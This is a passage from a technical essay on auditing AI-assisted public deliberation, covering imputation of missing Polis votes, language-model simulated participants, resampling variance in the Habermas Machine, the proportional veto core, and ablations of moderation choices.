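Open submission reduces this problem by letting participants raise their own subjects, but it does not give everyone an equal part in writing the options. In Gelauff's data, only 15.8 per cent of participants submitted a statement, and those who did may have had unusually strong views. Organisers and models can also shape the options later. Konya and colleagues asked participants open-ended questions, but GPT-4 then turned the most widely supported answers into policy clauses, and the organisers chose which clauses to include.

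A reasonable design would combine these approaches. The auditor would first put an open question to a fresh sample, with no example answers, and give the replies to two human authors with opposed briefs. A third author and a language model would each write a menu from the original brief alone. Before anyone votes, two people who don't know who wrote each menu would count the ideas that appear on only one. If the model's menu added almost nothing to the others, the auditor could drop it and spend the money on a second sample for one of the human menus.

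## Estimating votes on statements that participants never saw

When other authors write a counterfactual menu, meaning one the organisers could reasonably have offered but did not, the auditor has no votes on the new statements, so recomputing the result from stored votes doesn't work. Without votes, Polis estimates agreement at one half in every group. With two groups, each new statement therefore gets a group-aware consensus (GAC) score of 0.25, however many people would have supported it.

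The auditor wants to know how much support each new statement would have had, and whether including it would have changed the votes on the other statements. To find out, the auditor can ask new people, predict the missing votes from the ones participants cast, or have language models stand in for the participants. Only asking new people can answer both questions with real votes.

### Asking a fresh sample

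In the randomised comparison described in the previous section, one group of new participants (an arm) votes on the original menu and another votes on the new one. The original menu needs new votes too, because comparing votes on the new menu with votes from 2023 would mix the effect of the menu with three years of change in what people think about chatbots.

Suppose 500 people in each arm vote on a statement that appears on both menus, and about 70 per cent agree. The standard error of the difference between the arms is:

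√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) = 0.029

The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times this, or about 6 percentage points. A fall from 73 to 69 per cent could easily be chance, but a fall to 63 probably isn't. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, or 2,000 per arm. If the menus share 60 statements, about three will differ by more than the margin even when the menu has no effect, so one large difference is weak evidence of an effect.

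The calculation also assumes that all 500 people vote on the statement. In 2023, participants voted on about 38 of 275 statements. At that rate, only 69 of the 500 would vote on an average statement, and the margin would be 15 points. Reducing the margin to 6 points again would take about 3,600 people per arm, or a list of statements short enough for everyone to finish.

A cheaper version measures only the support for the new statements. One new sample votes on them and on some of the original statements. The auditor uses the votes on the original statements to place each new participant in an opinion group, which is needed to calculate the GAC, and to check whether the new participants vote like the first ones. This version cannot show how the new statements would have affected the rest of the result.

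Nobody can collect votes on every statement that someone might have written, so Chooi and colleagues treat the menu as a random sample of what a given source, such as a language model, could produce. They want to choose a statement that no group of voters can block under the veto condition described earlier, with a tolerance, ε, that makes blocking slightly harder. They prove that the number of statements to sample grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance requires about four times as many, and that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. A limited sample can therefore support a claim about an unlimited number of unseen statements, provided they come from the same source. The theorem covers choosing a single statement, not a list of 75 principles.

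### Predicting votes from other votes

An auditor who can't afford a new sample can use the stored votes, which contain some information about the missing ones. A participant would probably support a statement if people who usually vote the same way supported it. A common method, matrix factorisation, describes each participant and each statement by a short list of numbers, chosen so that together they reproduce the known votes. It then uses the same numbers to estimate the missing votes.

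According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Remesh, a commercial platform similar to Polis, already infers every vote it did not collect and combines real and inferred votes in the agreement percentages it reports. An auditor of a Remesh process should ask for the real votes separately.

Filling gaps in a statement's votes is much easier than predicting votes on a statement that has none. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, tested both tasks on the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their opinions since 1972. Their model combined a language model's representation of each question with features it learned for each respondent and year. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no", so guessing would score 0.5. When they hid scattered answers, the model scored 0.868, and matrix factorisation did almost as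 well at 0.856. When they hid whole questions, the model scored 0.701.

A counterfactual statement is like a hidden question in that there are no votes on it to learn from. Ordinary matrix factorisation therefore can't predict how people would vote on it, and the prediction has to come from the statement's text. Kim and Lee's best model used a language model with only seven billion parameters, and their smaller ones did worse, so a current model might do better than 0.701.

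Predictions also depend on why votes are missing. If votes are missing purely by chance, the known votes are a fair sample. If the gaps depend on something in the records, such as a participant's earlier votes, the auditor can adjust for it. But if the gaps depend on how people would have voted, for example because those who disliked a subject left as soon as statements about it appeared, any correction needs assumptions that the data can't confirm.

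### How Polis makes missing votes non-random

Polis chooses each participant's next statement by a weighted draw. Gelauff derived the weights, called priorities, from the source code. Let A be the number of agree votes on a statement, P the number of passes, S the number of all votes, and E the statement's distance from the centre of the opinion map, which is larger for statements that separate the groups. Then:

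a = (A + 1) ÷ (S + 2)

p = (P + 1) ÷ (S + 2)

priority = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

The last factor favours new statements. It starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten. Here is how the first five votes change the priority of a statement at the centre of the map, if it stays there:

| Votes so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| Five agree | 13.5 |
| Five disagree | 0.37 |
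| Five pass | 0.01 |

A statement that gets five early passes is about 1,300 times less likely to be shown than one that gets five early agreements. The first voters may have passed only because they found the statement unclear or had no opinion yet.

Bad luck in the first few votes can therefore have a lasting effect. If the first five people to see a popular statement happen to support it, Polis shows it often, and later votes correct any exaggeration in its score. But if those five happen to pass, Polis rarely shows it again, and its score stays too low. A method trained on the known votes may then predict that people dislike such statements.

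The formula was meant to apply from 2018, and the 2023 experiment took place before the software error that made all the weights equal, so the formula covers that experiment. Because the formula uses only recorded votes, an auditor can estimate how likely each statement was to come up at any moment and give more weight to votes that Polis was unlikely to collect. This weighting adjusts for the routing, but not for people's reasons for leaving. It also doesn't help with statements that received no votes.

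### What incomplete votes can hide

Even when votes are missing at random, the missing votes can contain information needed for a fair result. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) studies how to choose a short list of statements that represents everyone when each person votes on only a few. Its minimum standard is justified representation. For a list of k statements, this means that if at least one kth of the participants all approve of some statement, at least one of them must approve of something on the list.

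Suppose a list has room for two statements. Half the participants approve only of statement X, and the other half approve of both Y and Z. The list must include X, or half the participants will approve of nothing on it. But all three statements have 50 per cent support. If nobody voted on more than one of them, the data can't show that Y and Z have the same supporters, and an organiser might choose those two.

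With longer lists, the organiser may need to know how support overlaps across larger sets of statements. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the organiser decides in advance which statements each person will see, the number of participants needed can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements would then require about 2,000 times as many people. If the statements in the 2023 data had been shown at random, an average of fewer than three participants would have voted on all the statements in any given set of three, and nobody would have voted on all the statements in most sets of four.

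Their solution is to choose which statements each new participant sees based on earlier votes, as Polis does, but with a rule designed to find representative lists. The number of participants needed then grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. They tested a practical version on 13 Polis conversations, with 20 votes per person and three list lengths, and it met a strict test of representation in 83 per cent of cases. However, they first had to fill in missing votes by matrix factorisation, so some of the votes in the test were predictions. They did this only for the experiment, and they doubt that filling in votes could give the same guarantees as asking people.

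More recent evidence supports that doubt. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, compared prediction methods on 14 consultations from Polis, Remesh and the French platform Make.org. They hid 15 per cent of the votes for testing and checked whether each method preserved both individual votes and the collective result. Across methods and datasets, accuracy on individual votes explained only 5 per cent of the variation in how often predicted approval rates were statistically plausible.

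In the best case, the predicted approval rate for the worst-predicted group was off by about 22 percentage points on an average statement, enough to turn a clear winner into a loser. The figure probably overstates the problem, because two of the three datasets behind it have only about six votes per statement, so one wrong prediction can change a group's rate a lot. The plausibility measure also treats the people who voted on a statement as a fair sample of everybody, so a method that correctly adjusted for biased routing could score worse. On the other hand, Lequeu and colleagues hid scattered votes rather than whole statements, so a counterfactual menu would be a harder test.

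### Language models as participants

An auditor could instead give a language model a description of each participant, perhaps including some of their votes, and ask how that person would vote on a new statement. This requires no votes on the new statement. Wei and Zhu (2026) found in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that GPT-5-mini's predictions of people's ratings of their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. A conventional model needed roughly 1,000 real answers to do as well. But age, income and similar facts predict health better than they predict most opinions.

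A public input process also needs the right amount of disagreement, since its result depends on which statements win broad support. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested whether model agents reproduce the amount of disagreement in human group discussions. The data came from people who had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each person answered the puzzle before and after the discussion.

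Shao set aside 100 human groups and built a matching group of agents for each. Each agent started with one participant's answer from before the discussion, but did not see the correct answer or the human conversation. This setup kept the agents from solving the puzzle at the start, which they do much better than people. The agents then discussed the puzzle, using one DeepSeek model in either chat or reasoning mode. The same code scored people and agents.

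The raw results exaggerate the difference between them. Full consensus means that everyone ends with the same answer, and only 24 per cent of the human groups reached it, compared with 86 per cent of agent groups in chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode. But about a fifth of the people never posted a message, and the data simply carried their last recorded answer forward. Shao therefore made two further comparisons:

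| Comparison | Groups | Gap, chat mode | Gap, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every person spoke | 45 | 34.1 points | 44.4 points |
| Answers that people actually submitted | 98 | 34.0 points | 43.9 points |

Shao chose these comparisons after seeing the first results, so they are weaker evidence than a test planned in advance, but they reduce different flaws in the measurement and their results agree closely. Being right doesn't explain the agents' agreement either, because 74 per cent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer when Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern".

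This is only indirect evidence about votes on rules for a chatbot. Agents can converge on a logic puzzle because it has a correct answer, unlike a statement such as "The AI should put the common good above individual preferences". People on Polis also vote alone and have no need to reach agreement. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, full consensus in chat mode fell from 87 to 31 per cent, so much of the excess in that mode came from discussion. In reasoning mode, full consensus was still 91 per cent with the messages hidden.

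The error may even reverse. In a small classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents kept their starting opinions more than the students did and converged too little. With only 20 students in five groups, this is only weak evidence. Still, because the error may reverse, an auditor can't correct simulated votes by subtracting 34 or 44 points from the level of agreement, and has to measure the error on statements like the ones under audit.

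### Hiding known votes to measure the error

The auditor can check a prediction method by hiding votes that participants cast, predicting them, and comparing the predictions with the real votes. For a counterfactual menu, the auditor should hide every vote on a statement at once. Kim and Lee split their questions into ten sets and hid one set at a time. With 275 statements, the same split would hide 27 or 28 in each round. Near-duplicates should go into the same set, because otherwise the method could predict votes on a hidden statement from votes on its paraphrase. Kim and Lee took a similar precaution in one test by removing whole modules of related questions.

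The 2023 votes and the 75 final principles are public, so a language model's training data may include which statements won. The auditor should test the model on votes collected after its training data ends.

The auditor then uses the measured errors to test how secure a result is. Suppose a method predicts 90 per cent agreement with a new statement in Group A and 88 per cent in Group B. Its GAC would be 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.79, above the 2023 cut-off of 0.723. Suppose also that, when checked against the hidden votes, the prediction errors for each group have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The auditor draws many random errors of that size, adds them to the predictions and recomputes the score each time. If the errors in the two groups are independent, the statement falls below the cut-off in about a quarter of the draws. If they rise and fall together, it does so in nearly a third.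 The auditor should therefore report the statement as a probable winner.

This check can't reveal every error. People saw all the hidden statements, and those with enough votes to be useful are disproportionately the ones that Polis favoured. A new statement on a neglected subject may be harder to predict. Adding a small number of real votes on the new statements deals with this directly. Wei and Zhu use a method called prediction-powered inference:

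corrected estimate = average prediction for the large group + average of (actual vote − predicted vote) in the small sample

Suppose the model predicts that 78 per cent of the original 1,002 participants would support a new statement. The auditor then asks 200 new people, and 66 per cent agree, whereas the model predicted 76 per cent for them. The model overestimated their support by 10 points, so subtracting 10 from the original prediction gives a corrected estimate of 68 per cent. This correction assumes that both samples represent the same population, which is doubtful if they were taken several years apart.

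The correction removes the model's average bias, but the predictions may add little precision. If they accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in votes, the 200 real votes would give as much precision as about 263, and the margin of error for a statement with about 70 per cent agreement would fall from 6.4 to 5.5 percentage points. When Wei and Zhu estimated average opinions in the General Social Survey, the best language-model predictions increased the effective sample by only 2.8 per cent, equivalent to going from 200 votes to about 206. Those predictions were based only on facts such as age, education and income, so adding a participant's other votes might improve them.

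Predictions may therefore be most useful for deciding which statements justify the cost of real votes. An auditor with 60 new statements could predict each one's score and collect votes on those whose range of error includes the cut-off. The same sample should also vote on a few of the others, chosen at random, in case the model has put them on the wrong side of the cut-off.

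## How much consensus statements vary when a language model writes them again

On Polis, participants vote on statements from one shared list. In some newer systems, a language model writes the options from what participants say. Running such a system again produces new options even if nobody has changed their mind, so an auditor needs to know how much the result varies between runs before testing anything else.

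### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe experiments with 5,734 participants in the UK, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question goes through these steps:

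1. Each member of a group of about five people privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller reward model takes one person's opinion at a time and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The Schulze rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. It compares the candidates in pairs and, if the majorities form a cycle, favours the candidate with the strongest chain of majorities behind it.
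5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The group members rank these themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one.
6. The members write critiques of that statement. The machine uses them to write revised statements, the members rank those too, and then they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

An auditor who wants to repeat the machine's 2024 process should use 16 candidate statements, the number given by both the original paper and Chooi and colleagues. A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, mentions 32, but only as an example of how many the model might propose. Chooi and colleagues add that people ranked four winners, which fits the rankings of four statements that Delemazure analysed.

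On these figures, the model writes 64 candidates, and the predicted election selects the four that people see. According to the essay, tests that removed parts of the machine showed that this election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed.

People preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and in the three main sets of experiments they preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. These preferences don't show how much the statements would vary between runs, because a second run could have given the same people a different and equally popular statement. The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people in small groups discussed the same nine questions. The groups had different members, so any differences between their statements could have come from the people or the machine.

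### Four sources of variation

Resampling variance is how much the result varies when the same system runs again on the same opinions from the same people. In the Habermas Machine, it can come from four sources.

**Sampling.** The language model picks each word partly at random, so it writes a different set of 16 candidates each time.

The order in which the language model reads the opinions might change which points it emphasises. The reward model reads one person's opinion at a time, so the order can affect only which candidate statements the language model writes.

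If the reward model always gives the same prediction for the same text, its mistakes will not show up as differences between runs. For example, if it misjudged people who write in non-standard English, a risk the essay raises, it would do so in every run. An auditor can detect such mistakes only by using another reward model or by asking people for their real rankings.

**The human vote.** With five voters, one person who hesitates between two statements can change the winner.

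An organiser can remove the first source by fixing the model's random numbers, so that every run gives identical text. Outsiders can then reproduce the result, but it still depends on luck, because other random numbers would have given another statement. An organiser could also try many sets of random numbers and keep the one that gives the most convenient statement, so they should commit to the numbers before collecting any opinions.

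### A design that separates the sources

To measure each source of variation, an auditor can nest the repetitions inside one another. The auditor puts one group's opinions in ten random orders, and for each order the model writes ten sets of 16 candidates. Two reward models, trained on different halves of the same data, then each pick a winner from every set. This gives 1,600 candidates and 200 winners.

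Suppose the auditor scores each winner from 0 (firmly against a proposal) to 100 (firmly for it). The calculation starts at the innermost level and works outwards:

- **Reward model:** The two models' winners from the same set differ by an average squared difference of 40. Half of that, 20, is the variance due to the reward model.
- **Sampling:** The auditor averages the two winners from each set. Within one order, these averages have a variance of 50. The reward model accounts for 20 ÷ 2 = 10 of this, which leaves 40 for sampling.
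- **Order:** The averages for the ten orders have a variance of 9. Even if order made no difference, they would have a variance of 50 ÷ 10 = 5, so order accounts for 4.

The total variance is 64, which is a standard deviation of 8 points. Sampling causes 63 per cent of the variance, the reward model 31 per cent and order 6 per cent. In this invented case, the organisers should spend their money on more candidates and a better reward model, and need not worry much about the order.

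To measure how much the human vote varies, the auditor shows the same people the same four winning statements on two occasions. Suppose they choose differently on two of ten such ballots, and the two choices are 10 points apart each time. The average squared difference is 20, and the variance of the vote is half of that, or 10. The auditor should not add this to the 64 to get the total variance, because the vote could cancel some of the earlier variation, as it would if people always chose the most moderate of the four statements. To find the total, the auditor has to repeat the whole process, including the vote.

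One group and one question are not enough, because opinions on some subjects leave a model more room to vary what it writes. An auditor might repeat the design for 30 groups. Starting with the data that Tessler and colleagues released would take less work. Where the same version of the machine produced several winners from the same opinions, the differences between them show how much sampling still matters after the predicted election. The auditor would have to exclude cases where the researchers were comparing altered versions of the machine.

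### What 16 candidates can miss

Some positions may be missing from the candidates altogether. If a type of statement makes up a share p of what the model writes, the chance that it is absent from n independent draws is:

chance of absence = (1 − p)^n

A type that appears in 5 per cent of draws has a 0.95^16, or about 44 per cent, chance of being absent from 16 draws. The table gives this chance for other cases, and its last column covers all four sets of 16.

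| Share of draws | 16 draws | 32 draws | 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 5% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 1% | 85% | 72% | 53% |

Generating 32 candidates instead of 16 therefore makes uncommon statements much more likely to appear. Even with 64 draws, an idea that has a 1% chance of appearing in each draw will be absent about half the time.

People see only the winner of each set, so a statement can be written and still never reach them. Suppose the 5 per cent type wins the predicted election in half of the sets that contain it. It then has a 28 per cent chance of winning any one set and a 27 per cent chance of winning none of the four, in which case the group could not vote for it. An auditor can estimate these rates by drawing a few hundred candidates from the same opinions and counting the positions among them.

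### Do more candidates help?

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) compared two ways of using extra candidate statements. One was a version of the Habermas Machine built from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The other, best-of-N, draws N statements and keeps the one that scores best for the least satisfied person. They ran each method three times on opinions about five questions from the Habermas Machine's data.

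Blair and Larson measured satisfaction by egalitarian perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a perplexity of 7 means each word was, on average, as hard to guess as a choice among seven equally likely words. For each participant, they gave a model that person's opinion and measured how well it then predicted the consensus statement. The score is the highest perplexity among the participants, so lower is better. They calculated it once with Gemma and once with Llama 3.1 8B, which had not written the statements.

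| Candidates | Best-of-N, Gemma | Habermas, Gemma | Best-of-N, Llama | Habermas, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 15.5 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 17.1 | 7.7 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 17.4 | 7.7 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 7.3 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 7.4 | 15.6 | 7.6 | 12.8 |

Best-of-N improved up to about 20 candidates and then levelled off. The Habermas procedure showed no clear improvement at any number.

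Extra candidates may still help the Habermas Machine in ways this comparison does not measure. Best-of-N was bound to do well because it chooses statements by the same kind of score that the comparison uses to judge them. The Habermas procedure chooses by predicted rankings and the Schulze rule, which follows majorities and gives no special weight to the least satisfied person. With more candidates, it could have found statements that most people liked better without improving this score. When Blair and Larson had GPT-4.1 rank the statements on each participant's behalf, the two methods were nearly equal at five candidates. The worst rank that any participant gave averaged 5.40 out of 6 for the Habermas procedure and 5.33 for best-of-N.

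The score is also a weak stand-in for human approval. Blair and Larson compared the likelihoods behind it with ratings from 42 people, who had each written about abortion and rated five statements. They call the correlation "somewhat low", though it rose as the model processed more of each person's opinion. Their version of the machine also prompted a general-purpose model, whereas Tessler and colleagues trained models for the task in the original.

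Another of their experiments shows resampling variance more directly, using three questions and Llama 3.1 8B, again with three runs per method. On the question of whether we are living in a golden age of democracy, the Habermas procedure with four candidates and one round of critiques had an average score of 10.6 and a standard deviation of 4.8 between runs. The standard deviation was 1.2 for best-of-four and 0.4 for beam search, which builds a statement word by word and keeps the versions that score best for the least satisfied person. The Habermas procedure also varied the most on the other two questions.

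Three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to six times it. A method can also produce the same one-sided statement every time, so beam search's consistency doesn't prove that it is fair.

### Different words or a different position

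Perplexity also depends on vocabulary, so statements from two runs can get different scores even when they recommend the same thing. For an audit of rules, a change in what a statement recommends matters much more than a change in its wording.

Tessler and colleagues developed a way to separate a statement's position from its wording. They embed one text that supports a proposal ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and one that opposes it. The line between the two embeddings is the position axis. They then calculate where any other text falls along that line and treat the rest of its embedding as a remainder. An auditor can do this with the statements from repeated runs. If the statements fall close together on the axis but differ in the remainder, the runs probably reached the same position in different words.

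The method is only approximate. People's written opinions had positions that correlated at 0.64 with the ratings they gave separately, so position on the axis explained about 41 per cent of the variation in ratings. It also reduces every disagreement to a single dimension. Consider three statements about a chatbot's memory:

- "The AI should remember conversations only if the user agrees."
- "Before storing what someone has said, the AI should ask permission."
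- "The AI should remember conversations unless the user objects."

The first two state the same rule in different words. The third shares most of its words with the first but reverses what happens when the user says nothing. Checking whether a system could obey one statement while breaking the other is a better test for rules than placing them on a single axis from "store conversations" to "do not store them", which might put all three close together. Two people who don't know which run produced which statement can check each pair this way.

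An auditor can also use the position axis to see how statements vary around an average. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight the group statements gave to minority opinions. On average, 29 per cent of a group was in the minority, and the first statements gave the minority a weight of 0.29. In the revised statements the weight rose to 0.36. An average of 0.29 could mean that nearly every statement weighted the minority in proportion to its size, or that half the statements gave it no weight and the other half gave it twice its share. An auditor could find out which by running the machine many times on the same opinions and reporting the whole range of results.

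### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues make a similar objection. They accept that minorities influenced the statements on average, but want a guarantee that holds in every deliberation. The Schulze rule doesn't provide one, since it can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. It also doesn't account for statements that the model could have written but didn't.

The proposal uses the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It lets every group of voters block options in proportion to the group's size. Suppose 100 people consider 100 statements. A group of 30 can block a statement if there are more than 70 others that all 30 prefer to it. For a group of 60, more than 40 such statements are enough. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

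For a language model there is no fixed list to count, so Chooi and colleagues replace the number of statements with a probability. Let D be the distribution of statements that the model produces from a given prompt, and let μ(S) be the chance that a new draw belongs to a set S. The tolerance, ε, raises the share of statements that a group must prefer. A group T, out of n voters, blocks statement a if there is a set S such that:

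every member of T prefers every statement in S to a, and μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

With ε = 0.05, the group of 30 can block a statement if it prefers more than 75 per cent of what the model would write to that statement. The statements that no group can block form the ε-proportional veto core. The critical ε of a statement is the smallest tolerance at which it belongs to the core, so a lower critical ε means better common ground.

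Some tolerance is necessary because, if there are infinitely many statements and everybody prefers each one to the one before, each statement is blocked by the next when ε is zero. With any tolerance above zero, the core always contains at least a share ε of the distribution. If the 100 voters take turns striking out the statements they like least, each removing 0.95 per cent of the distribution, 5 per cent is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that no group can block any of the remaining statements.

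### Why finding a good statement takes more draws than writing one

Since the core makes up at least ε of the distribution, about 1/ε draws are likely to include a member of it. With ε = 0.05, 60 draws include a member at least 95 per cent of the time. In the worst case, where the core is exactly 5 per cent of the distribution, 16 draws miss it 44 per cent of the time, as calculated earlier.

Telling which statement is the good one takes many more draws. Suppose the model writes only two statements, A and B, and half of the voters prefer each. If A makes up 56 per cent of draws, its supporters can block B, because 56 is more than 50 + 5, but B's supporters cannot block A. If B makes up 56 per cent, the reverse is true. An auditor who doesn't know the shares has to use the draws to work out which statement is more common.

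With 16 draws and a coin toss to settle ties, the auditor gets this wrong about 32 per cent of the time. With 400 draws, which is 1/0.05², the risk falls below 1 per cent. The margin of error of an estimated share shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so detecting a difference of about ε takes about 1/ε² draws. This explains the worst-case limit mentioned earlier, which no method can avoid. The same argument applies to voters who are almost evenly split, so many voters cannot make up for too few statements, or the other way round.

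Chooi and colleagues also give a simple procedure. As the tolerance shrinks, the number of draws it needs grows only slightly faster than 1/ε², but the number itself is far larger. Draw a large number of statements, pick a voter at random, remove the remaining statement that this voter likes least, and repeat with new random voters until one statement is left. The required number of draws is:

τ = (8/ε²) × log[(32/ε²δ) × log(32/ε²δ)]

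Here δ is the accepted risk of failure. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 10,800 statements for a tolerance of 0.1 and about 48,000 for a tolerance of 0.05. These numbers don't depend on the size of the population or the shape of the distribution.

These are worst-case figures, and much smaller samples may do well in practice. But nobody can read 10,800 statements to find the one they like least. An organiser who wanted the full guarantee would probably need a model to predict each voter's least favourite, and the guarantee would then apply to the predicted preferences instead of the real ones.

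### How the rules performed in simulations

Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on small samples, using six political topics. They had GPT-5 mini play 100 invented Americans, writing one statement as each person and ranking all 100 statements as each. Each voting rule then chose a statement using only 20 random voters and 20 random statements. They calculated the critical ε of that choice against all 100 voters and all 100 statements, and averaged the results over 40 trials per topic. Three of the topics appear below.

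| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0063 | 0.0050 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0128 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0072 |

Veto by consumption always picks from the veto core of the sample, and it came close to zero on every topic. Twenty statements were therefore enough here, far fewer than the formula requires. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics. The standard rules ranked in the same order on real preference data from PrefLib, a public collection.

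The case against the Schulze rule is weaker than the ratios make it look. Its critical ε on abortion was 13 times that of veto by consumption, but with 100 voters, an ε of 0.01 corresponds to one voter. On most topics even a random statement had a critical ε of about 0.01, so common ground was easy to find. The same model wrote the statements and played the voters, and real people may disagree more, or about different things.

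The researchers also let a model write a new consensus statement instead of choosing from the 20. This worked well for the general population. But when all the voters were conservatives, a model that knew only the topic wrote statements on abortion with an average critical ε of 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a random statement. An ε of 0.28 could mean, for example, that 90 per cent of the voters preferred the same 38 per cent of the original statements to the new one. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered the average to 0.11, compared with 0.001 for veto by consumption.

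An audit that only reruns the same model has a serious weakness. If the model's statements misrepresent a population in the same way each time, they can agree closely with one another and still be poor common ground. Swapping models may not help if different models share the same tendencies, so the auditor needs rankings from the people concerned.

### The guarantee depends on the source of statements

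The veto core takes account of statements that nobody has drawn, but weights them by how often the chosen source would write them. Suppose 30 per cent of participants prefer the same set of alternatives to a statement. At a tolerance of 0.05, they can block the statement if the model writes those alternatives more than 75 per cent of the time. With one prompt it writes them 80 per cent of the time, which is enough, but with another it writes them only 60 per cent of the time. The result changes with the prompt even though nobody's preferences have changed, so this is menu dependence at an earlier stage, in the prompt instead of the list.

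A position the model never writes has a probability of zero, so it gives its supporters no blocking power. Drawing a larger sample from the same model and prompt doesn't help them. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with several defensible prompts and models, and report the critical ε of the winning statement under each.

Chooi and colleagues suggest some principled choices of source. One is a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, because such models seem more politically moderate. Another is to give each statement a probability in proportion to its total value to the voters, so that the more people value a statement, the larger the group needed to block it. This second choice has a clear justification, but the organisers would first have to know how much every voter values every possible statement.

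### Several statements, or a lottery between them

Generative social choice, a framework by Sara Fish and colleagues, protects minorities without needing a veto. As Chooi and colleagues describe it, the aim is to find several statements that together represent the population, instead of one that everybody can accept. If 60 per cent of people want a chatbot to forget conversations and 40 per cent want it to remember them, a list of five statements could give three to the first group and two to the second.

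The two approaches also use the language model differently. For the veto core, the model only has to produce random statements from a fixed source. In generative social choice, it has to write the statement that best meets a stated goal, such as pleasing a given set of people as much as possible. Its guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a probability distribution, but it assumes that the model succeeds. Blair and Larson object that nobody can see how the model interprets such a goal or which trade-offs it makes, so the power to set the agenda may pass from the organisers to the model.

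Rerunning the model partly tests the assumption that its first statement was the best available. If a second attempt at the same request produces a statement that the same people like better, the assumption is false. Ten more attempts that produce nothing better make it more credible, though the model may be missing the same idea every time.

A developer who needs a single rule on chatbot memory can't adopt all five statements. A representative list is more useful earlier, when deciding which options to include, while the veto core is better suited to choosing the final rule.

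Blair and Larson propose a third option for cases where no single statement is fair to everyone, which is to choose the statement by a lottery in the ex-ante core. A lottery is in the ex-ante core if no group could take its proportional share of the probability, assign it to other statements, and make at least one member better off and none worse off. Suppose two people each value a different statement at 1 and the other's at 0. If the system always picks the first person's statement, the second gets 0, but could get 0.5 by assigning their half of the probability to their own statement. A lottery with equal chances gives each of them 0.5, and neither can do better alone.

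Blair and Larson prove that the lottery with the highest product of expected values always meets this condition. Finding it requires listing every statement the system could write, which is feasible only for short texts or for statements built from large ready-made blocks. They also prove that limiting the system to such blocks can make the result worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

When the organisers have announced a lottery, it is no longer a defect if different runs produce different statements. The auditor would instead check that the system follows the published odds. For example, a statement with a 30 per cent chance should be chosen about 21 to 39 times in 100 runs.

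## Removing statements and restoring rejected ones

In the 2023 experiment, participants wrote most of the statements and moderators decided which ones others could vote on. An auditor can test how this selection affected the results by removing statements that people voted on or restoring ones that the moderators rejected. These tests are ablations, in which the auditor removes one component, such as a statement or a moderation rule, to see what changes.

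| Test | What the auditor does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out one statement | Deletes each statement in turn and recomputes the result | Does any other rule's place depend on this statement? |
| Leave out one author | Deletes everything one participant wrote | Can one prolific person change the rules for everybody? |
| Leave out the seeds | Deletes the organisers' opening statements | How far do the organisers' examples affect which other statements win? |
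| Undo one moderation rule | Restores everything the moderators rejected under that rule | What did the rule keep out? |
| Replace the moderator | Gives the same submissions and written rules to somebody else | How much depends on who applied the rules? |

A few people can write a large share of the statements. *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (Bhatia and Sukthankar, 2024) used data from four New Zealand conversations in which 96 people wrote 752 statements, or about eight each. An auditor who deletes an author's statements should keep that person's votes on everyone else's statements.

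The seed test here is stricter than the one in the grid of 144 versions, which stopped seeds from winning but still used the votes on them to form opinion groups. The eight potentially controversial seeds from 2023 all lost in their original form, but they may still have affected how the software grouped participants, and so which other statements scored well. An auditor can check this by deleting the seeds' columns from the published votes.

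### What one removal does

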